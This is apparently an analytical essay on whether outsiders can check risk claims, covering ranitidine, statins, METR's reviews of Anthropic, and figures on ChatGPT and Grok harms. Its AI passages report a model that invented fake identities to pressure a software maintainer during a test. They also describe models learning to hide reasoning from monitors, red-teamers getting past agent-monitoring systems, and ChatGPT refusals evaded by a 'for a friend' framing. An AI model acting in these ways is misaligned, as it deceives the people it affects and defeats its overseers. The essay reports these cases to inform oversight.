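The test itself had created most of that NDMA. Valisure used a standard method that heats the sample to 130°C, and at high temperatures ranitidine breaks down into pieces that can form NDMA. The FDA switched to a method that doesn't need such heat. The highest level it reported that autumn was 2.38 parts per million, or about 360 nanograms in a 150 mg tablet. That is nearly four times the daily limit, but less than a thousandth of Valisure's reading.

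Valisure had recognised the problem with heat and also tested tablets at body temperature in artificial stomach fluid. It found about 300,000 nanograms of NDMA, but only after adding far more nitrite than a stomach normally contains. A small Stanford study from 2016 had seemed to show that ranitidine turned into NDMA in the body, but the researchers retracted it in 2021 because their method, too, had probably produced NDMA. The FDA ran its own trial, which Florian and colleagues reported in *Effect of Oral Ranitidine on Urinary Excretion of N-Nitrosodimethylamine* (2021). Eighteen healthy volunteers excreted no more NDMA after taking ranitidine than after a placebo.

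The FDA nevertheless asked companies to withdraw ranitidine in April 2020. Its tests, and those of another private laboratory, had found that NDMA builds up slowly in tablets during ordinary storage and faster in warm places. Patients could not tell how old a tablet was or whether it had got hot in transit, and other heartburn drugs did not have the problem. Valisure was therefore right that the drug was unstable, although its figure was wrong by a factor of thousands. Without its petition, the tablets might have stayed on sale for years.

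Whether ranitidine gave anyone cancer is a separate question. *Ranitidine Use and Incident Cancer in a Multinational Cohort* (You and colleagues, 2023) followed about 1.2 million people who took ranitidine or a similar drug. Cancer was 4% more common among ranitidine users, with a confidence interval from 3% less common to 12% more common. Most other large studies also found no clear increase. However, *Exposure to Ranitidine and Risk of Bladder Cancer* (Cardwell and colleagues, 2021), a Scottish study, found 22% higher odds of bladder cancer among users. When researchers examine so many types of cancer, a few such results will appear by chance.

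These studies are much better at refuting Valisure's number than the FDA's. The 96-nanogram limit is meant to correspond to one extra cancer per 100,000 people who take that dose daily for 70 years. If risk rises in proportion to the dose, 3 million nanograms a day would cause cancer in nearly a third of lifelong users, and the effect would be clear in any large study. At 360 nanograms, the figure would be about 4 in 100,000, which is too small to detect in any study of this kind.

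American courts have mostly sided with the companies on the science. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida, Robin Rosenberg, threw out thousands of claims because she found the methods of the claimants' experts unreliable. She noted that no scientist outside the litigation had concluded that ranitidine causes cancer. A Delaware judge let similar experts testify in 2024 in about 75,000 cases, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision in July 2025, saying the judge had applied too lenient a standard. The first verdict came in May 2024, when an Illinois jury found for GSK, which developed the drug, and another manufacturer.

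GSK still agreed in October 2024 to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 claims, without admitting liability. That is less than $30,000 per claim, which may reflect the cost and risk of fighting 80,000 cases more than the evidence. The company also agreed to pay $70 million to resolve a suit Valisure had brought on the government's behalf. A critic can therefore profit from a badly wrong number if the product has a real fault.

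### Statins and the missing placebo group

In October 2013 the *BMJ* published two articles saying that statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, cause side effects in about a fifth of patients. In one, John Abramson of Harvard, who had worked as an expert for people suing drug companies, and three colleagues argued against giving statins to people at low risk of heart disease. Aseem Malhotra, a British cardiologist, wrote the other.

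Both relied on *Discontinuation of Statins in Routine Care Settings* (Zhang and colleagues, 2013), which examined the records of 107,835 patients in Boston. For 17.4% of them, a doctor had noted a problem that might have been due to a statin. But the study had no comparison group, and middle-aged people often have aches whether or not they take a statin. Many of the patients who stopped taking their statin tried one again later, and more than 90% of those who did were still taking one a year after the original problem.

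Rory Collins, who led a large group of statin researchers at Oxford, complained that the figure would frighten patients off a life-saving drug. The *BMJ* withdrew the statements in May 2014. Collins wanted it to retract both articles, but an independent panel decided that corrections were enough because the articles' main arguments did not depend on the error.

The best estimate now comes from the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which Collins's group helps to run and which has individual-level data from the major trials. Its 2022 paper, *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, pooled 19 trials in which 123,940 people took a statin or a placebo without knowing which. Over about four years, 27.1% of the statin group reported muscle pain or weakness, which is higher than the *BMJ*'s figure, but so did 26.6% of the placebo group.

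Almost all of the excess came in the first year, when statins caused about 11 extra muscle complaints for every 1,000 people. About 1 in 15 of the muscle complaints from statin users that year was due to the drug. The *BMJ* articles had treated every complaint as a side effect.

In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (2026), the collaboration then examined 66 other side effects listed on statin labels, including memory loss, depression and poor sleep. It found good evidence for four: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling. In 2024 it had confirmed that statins increase cases of diabetes, by 10% at low or moderate doses and 36% at high doses. A group that only wanted statins to look safe would have had little reason to publish that finding.

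Critics have two serious objections, one of which is about funding. Drug companies paid for most of the trials, and the Oxford unit has received large industry grants to run some of them, although its staff don't accept personal fees from drug companies. Charities and public research bodies, including the British Heart Foundation, paid for the pooled analyses. The Cochrane sponsorship review did not settle whether industry funding affects reported side-effect rates.

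The other objection is that outsiders can't redo the collaboration's calculations, because it obtained the data on condition that it would not pass them on. Fiona Godlee, the *BMJ*'s editor at the time, campaigned for it to release the data. She also had a point about timing. When Collins attacked the *BMJ* articles, the collaboration had not yet collected the trials' full side-effect records, so his side, though right, couldn't prove its case as thoroughly as it later did.

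Critics also point out that some trials dropped people before the main phase began. In the Heart Protection Study, which the Oxford group ran, everyone first took a statin for a few weeks, and about a third of them never joined the main trial. Most of these people probably left for reasons other than side effects, but anyone who felt ill on the drug could leave too, which would lower the side-effect rate measured in the main trial.

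Two smaller trials avoid most of these problems. Their researchers did not depend on company money, and they recruited people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects or were thinking about it. Wood and colleagues (2020) gave 60 such people statins, placebos or nothing in different months and asked them to score their symptoms every day. The average score was 8.0 with no tablets, 15.4 with placebos and 16.3 with statins. The symptoms were real, but placebos raised the score 90% as much as statins did. Herrett and colleagues (2021) followed 200 people with a similar design and found no difference in muscle symptoms between statin and placebo.

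These trials are too small to rule out rare harms or to show that nobody is sensitive to statins. But they make it hard to argue that the Oxford figures are low because of who paid for the trials behind them. The "one in five" claim has not held up, but outsiders still can't check the pooled analysis that did the most to replace it.

### What the FDA's access did and did not achieve

Companies' user fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, yet the FDA judged antidepressants far more harshly than the journals did. Because it had seen the trial plans in advance, companies couldn't hide a failed trial from it or change the main outcome afterwards. This gave Turner's team a reliable standard, which outsiders usually lack. For Tamiflu, researchers had to campaign for four years to get comparable reports. With Avandia, the FDA could order GSK to give new reviewers the raw records from the RECORD trial,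 which no critic could have done.

But the FDA did not have to publicise what it knew. While doctors were reading that 94% of antidepressant trials had succeeded, the agency's own reviews showed that about half had. Some of those reviews were available only to people who knew to request them. In 2006 GSK also sent the FDA a pooled analysis of its own Avandia trials, which suggested a rise of about 30% in heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The public heard nothing until Nissen and Wolski published their analysis the following year.

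The FDA also depends on companies to send it all their data. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report some safety data on Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement with the US Justice Department that also covered other drugs. Full access to a trial's data also can't make up for having too few patients, or for doctors knowing which treatment each patient was taking.

Some problems never appear in trial data. Ranitidine had been on sale for more than 35 years before a pharmacy with a laboratory noticed that it was unstable. Regulators can also allow unnecessary warnings, because they get more blame for missing ones. They let statin labels accumulate dozens of side effects, many from reports by individual patients and doctors, although large placebo-controlled trials could have shown that most of these were no more common with the drug than with a placebo.

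The FDA also doesn't routinely share individual-level data with outsiders. A researcher who doubts the agency's interpretation of a trial usually has to ask the company for the data, as Wallach's team did, and may lose access to the files before anyone asks about the results.

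## Can outside evaluators check AI developers' risk claims?

Unlike drug companies, AI developers in the United States aren't legally required to give a regulator their raw data. Some developers instead publish risk reports on their own models and invite outsiders to review the reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example because one evaluator, METR, has reviewed its reports several times since October 2025 and has become more critical of them.

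A risk report starts as an internal document. Staff gather test results, surveys and training records and use them to argue for a conclusion, such as that the chance of a catastrophe is very low. The company removes whatever it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive and publishes the rest. Journalists then summarize the published version in a sentence or two. Information can be lost at each step. An evaluator who reads the private version can check whether the public one is a fair summary, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Checking that the evidence itself is accurate is much harder, and METR has managed it only occasionally.

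### From agreement to objections

Anthropic's first such report, in 2025, was about sabotage, the risk that a model might act on aims its makers never intended and so contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 because the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

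METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report in response to many of METR's points, the review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

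An evaluator can improve a report just by asking good questions. But METR relied on Anthropic to investigate itself and disclose what it found. METR tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

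In March 2026 METR (2026) found the evidence in a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, generally clear. METR's next review, in May, covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

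Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". And the argument covered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced the researchers.

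METR still agreed the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. The second reason is weaker because it depends on someone noticing and reporting such automation. Both reasons relied on evidence that appeared after the model was released.

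METR published two versions of the May review. One covered the report as Anthropic first issued it, and the other anticipated the company's corrections. METR recommended that readers use the first, which kept the criticism on record despite the corrections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

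### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 report best shows how a claim can change before it reaches the public. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its researchers considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Press reports repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which told readers that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast because of AI.

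Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

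The public statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it matched Anthropic's best guess. But a reader would naturally have imagined a figure well below 2, and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above 2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic said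 in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording but accepted its conclusions about catastrophic risk. That may simply be because the models posed little risk. But nobody has yet seen METR reject such a conclusion, so its willingness to do so is untested.

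The reviews of the February and August reports each took roughly three months. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much during a three-month review as they used to in six months.

### METR measures the acceleration itself

METR published its own estimate on the same day as its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

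Anthropic gave METR deep but selective access. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, which no outsider could otherwise have obtained, but it did not ask to use those models and Anthropic did not offer them. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but a company that can withdraw a question can prevent an unwelcome finding without redacting anything.

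METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
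| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval excludes 1, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row shows the results of different analytical choices, such as how to model the spread of task difficulty, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A year now brings about 13 months of progress at the old pace if the ratio is 1.1, and nearly three years if it is 2.9.

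The earlier rate used for comparison is another weak point. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and has risen 19 a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's early scores understated its progress and the true earlier rise was 13.5 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR gave such an understatement as one possible reason for the lower figure in the fourth row. The other was that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

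METR also drew on evidence it could not publish in reaching its overall judgement, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, questions how far it applies to messier real-world work.

AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. It thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace and everything else about 0.2. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same share would mean that AI adds about 0.3.

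These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the August report, because Anthropic had compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with past progress, which already included some help from AI. A third kind of figure came from Slack polls, in which staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less, since a researcher who can write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

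Little of this reached the wider public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That summary left out METR's limit to well-specified tasks and its range of 1.3 to 3, and compared against a single point a year earlier instead of a 19-month period. METR had stated its doubts plainly, so better evaluation alone won't fix how findings are reported to the public.

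### What Anthropic took out

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

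METR listed the types of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said readers therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Earlier redactions had mattered less. In October 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable, and it persuaded the company to summarise some of what it had cut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about how the research itself was going, and the best evidence on that is the information a rival would most like to have.

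Anthropic's reason is therefore plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commerce, because helping other developers move faster could raise the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what is secret. METR saw the redacted material and could have endorsed the redactions, as it did in 2025. According to Brinsa, this time it recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

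Cotra (2026) had warned about this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in her own name, argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement in a field that has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Her employer then had to ask the public to trust its judgement on evidence it wasn't allowed to show.

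On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the unredacted METR report by 4 December or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but said the missing information was too sensitive to share. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She did not go through the redactions one by one.

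Byrne (2026) replied within hours in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems right, since Anthropic's stated concern is that rivals might learn from the material, and they could learn from a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. But the risk of a leak grows with each reader, and a committee has staff and advisers as well as members.

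Even if Byrne gets the report, the public would have to trust two inspectors instead of one, much as it has to trust the few people who have read Toyota's throttle software. A committee could still help by confirming that the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to get the full report too, by subpoena if necessary.

### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and relies on donors. Its *Updates* record new support in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, which directs philanthropists' money to large projects, and about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

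METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for testing are like a car lent by its maker to a crash laboratory. But the objection has some force, because METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them.

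Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these would have to step aside. METR also disclosed that a member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure lets readers take a tie into account but doesn't remove it. Review by a colleague is a better safeguard, though it wouldn't help if the whole office had the same sympathies.

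Nobody has run an experiment on AI evaluators like Murrie's on forensic experts, so the size of any such bias is unknown. Embedding evaluators with a developer could make it worse. Six METR staff have had Anthropic equipment and workspace since October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Feeling part of a team is a suspected cause of allegiance among forensic experts, and people who share an office for months are likely to feel it.

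The argument about donors is more indirect. Gyges says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient paid for. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

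In a social media post, Bass (2026) takes the argument further. He puts the Anthropic shares held by one foundation, Good Ventures, at more than $7 billion, says that METR's funders depend on them, and concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". The figure is Bass's own, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Anthropic could cancel an auditor's contract, but it can't order a shareholder's foundation to stop a grant. Under Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but a donor's shares give an evaluator a less direct interest than its own shares would.

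Suppose, though, that some of METR's donors do want Anthropic's shares to rise. They would gain little if METR called a risk report inadequate or said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But a finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before could please an investor. It could also please a donor who fears AI, and it supports METR's own case for funding, since the $71 million is partly for tracking AI that improves itself. Anthropic's interests were mixed, because fast progress impresses investors but also invites regulation. Several parties might therefore benefit from a high number, and few of those with access had a clear reason to argue for a low one. This doesn't mean that the number is wrong, but it makes the redactions a more serious problem.

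METR's published record counts in its favour, since a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to write the May review. Its greater weakness is that it depends on access that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies show it in future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, while a company can ask METR to leave. METR, with about 35 employees, is also tiny compared with the companies it assesses.

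Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, can also request an external review, but had not requested one of the August report. An evaluator chosen by the trust would at least not be chosen by the managers whose report it was checking.

### Who could have stopped publication?

Developers' formal powers over evaluators vary widely, and they don't reliably predict how much the public gets to see.

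| Evaluation | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| METR's review of Anthropic, 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any of it | Made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |
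| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Too early to say |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Decline to submit a model | Anthropic declined in September 2026 |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, 2024 | Keep its funding secret, by contract | OpenAI's role stayed hidden for weeks |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in the second row, states that Anthropic could have blocked the work altogether, yet asked only for minor changes and clarifications. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's own report, so they had few secrets to reveal. The November team faced weaker formal restrictions but had much more removed, because it had seen much more. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may be able to show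 less of the evidence for them.

A company's right to veto an evaluator's report is worse than a right to redact it, even if the company never uses the veto. Readers can see a gap in a published report, particularly if the evaluator is allowed to point it out, but they may never hear of a report the company blocked. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a draft in advance, without readers being able to tell. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, it can't veto the embedded METR team's risk reports, but its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

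In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Having four assessors is better than having one because a company would find it harder to dismiss a worrying finding that several of them reached separately. That benefit depends on their scopes overlapping, so that more than one assessor examines the same subject.

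A successful attack on a safety system is easier to believe than some other kinds of evaluation, because it proves that a weakness exists, whatever the attacker's sympathies. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new ways past it. A METR employee had successfully attacked Anthropic's equivalent system in March. Such attacks don't show how many weaknesses remain, and outsiders may not be able to confirm the repairs. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

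The UK's AI Security Institute avoids several of METR's problems. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need fees from developers or money from donors who might own shares in them. A minister said in an answer of 3 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic.

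But developers can decline to submit their models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the institute. Both statements may be true, since the institute could test most leading models and miss one. Still, a public laboratory that needs an invitation is much weaker than the FDA. The institute could also lose its "strong relationships" by publishing an unwelcome result.

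The institute's own reputation can also be at stake. Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. It may well be right, but it was judging the consequences of its own test, and the developer was the one that published the bad news.

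FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, measures ability rather than danger, but it shows what can go wrong when an evaluator can't disclose the terms of its agreement with a developer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that also designed the index behind METR's main estimate, released it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch did not mention OpenAI's support for the work in its paper until that day, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

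Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI also had many of the benchmark's problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch kept back a separate set of problems to check whether it had.

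The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. OpenAI had given its December version more computing power, the released model was a different one, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But a reader in December 2024 couldn't judge the 25% score properly, because the first public account of the benchmark had left out who paid for it and who could see the answers.

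METR's right to announce redactions prevents that kind of failure. Readers of its November assessment know that the best evidence is missing, who removed it and why, but they still can't repeat the analysis. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

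## How reliable are the alarming figures about AI?

Many of the figures people quote as proof of AI's harms come with less explanation than METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some of the best-known figures are more reliable than others. A campaign group's count of sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok has held up well, but MIT's business school withdrew a paper on ransomware, and most of a surge in child-abuse reports turned out to be one company's false alarms. Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's figures on its users' mental health, and nobody can check an estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

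### Chatbots and mental health

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups may overlap, so these counts shouldn't be added together.

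Only OpenAI could produce these numbers, because only OpenAI can search the conversations. Its interests in publishing them were mixed, even though doing so looks like a report against its own interest. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) included the estimates but was mainly about an improvement. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. That improvement looks more important if the problem is big, but OpenAI also benefits if the problem looks rare, as it does when reported as a share like 0.07%.

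Such small shares are also very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and a detection system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would report 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false alarms. Missing people who only hint at their plans would instead lower the reported share. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger without seeing the conversations.

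The best-known critical figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tighter control of online platforms. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. They sent each prompt 20 times through the API, the connection programmers use, rather than the ordinary app. The center's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of the 1,200 responses were harmful. The researchers could easily get around refusals, for example by saying the question was for a friend.

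The testers chose the prompts and judged the answers, so the 53% describes how ChatGPT handled those 60 prompts. Gentler prompts would have lowered the figure and more provocative ones would have raised it. The figure is also less precise than it looks, because repeating one prompt 20 times mostly measures how consistent the chatbot is. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 1,200 independent tests, but about 13 points with 60 independent prompts, and even that assumes the prompts were a random sample of what teenagers ask.

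OpenAI's own tests have the same limitation. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental health tests around cases its models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

But the Center was right that the safeguards could fail. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then produced detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because its software underestimated how serious the content was.

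Multiplying the two figures would not show that ChatGPT gives harmful answers to 53% of 1.2 million suicidal people every week. The people in OpenAI's count weren't typing the Center's prompts, most of them probably weren't teenagers, and OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies.

Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT causes harm. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, and some of them would have been just as unwell without a chatbot. The Center counted bad answers to invented users. To estimate harm, a researcher would need to know what happened to real users afterwards and what happened to similar people who never used ChatGPT. OpenAI has the conversations but usually not the outcomes, which health services record without access to the conversations.

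### Counting Grok's images

The Center's 2026 estimate about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is much stronger. Grok posts its images on X, Musk's social network, where outsiders can collect them. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a tool that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

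An AI-assisted count found that 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) were sexualised. The Center scaled this up to 3,002,712 images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The count also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

Chance adds little error to a sample this large. The 95% interval for the total is about 1% either way, and for the images of children it runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, because the Center counted people in underwear or swimwear and didn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from a text description. The three million total is therefore not a count of the times Grok undressed a real person without consent.

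The New York Times (2026), which wasn't campaigning on the issue, got a similar figure for women. It used two AI models to sort 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The Center's figure, according to The Independent, was almost two million in 11 days, or about 180,000 a day. The newspaper's method looked for women, so it didn't test the figure for children. Both counts could also be too high if both defined "sexualised" broadly.

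The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people digitally. Musk said that users who made such images of children would "suffer consequences". Neither the company nor Musk disputed the count in these responses. Techdirt reports that police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. The Center's warning was therefore right, and its figure is a reasonable estimate of what it set out to count.

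### A million false alarms

American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC's reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". Companies and members of the public sent 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times first reported the 2025 figure that July, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

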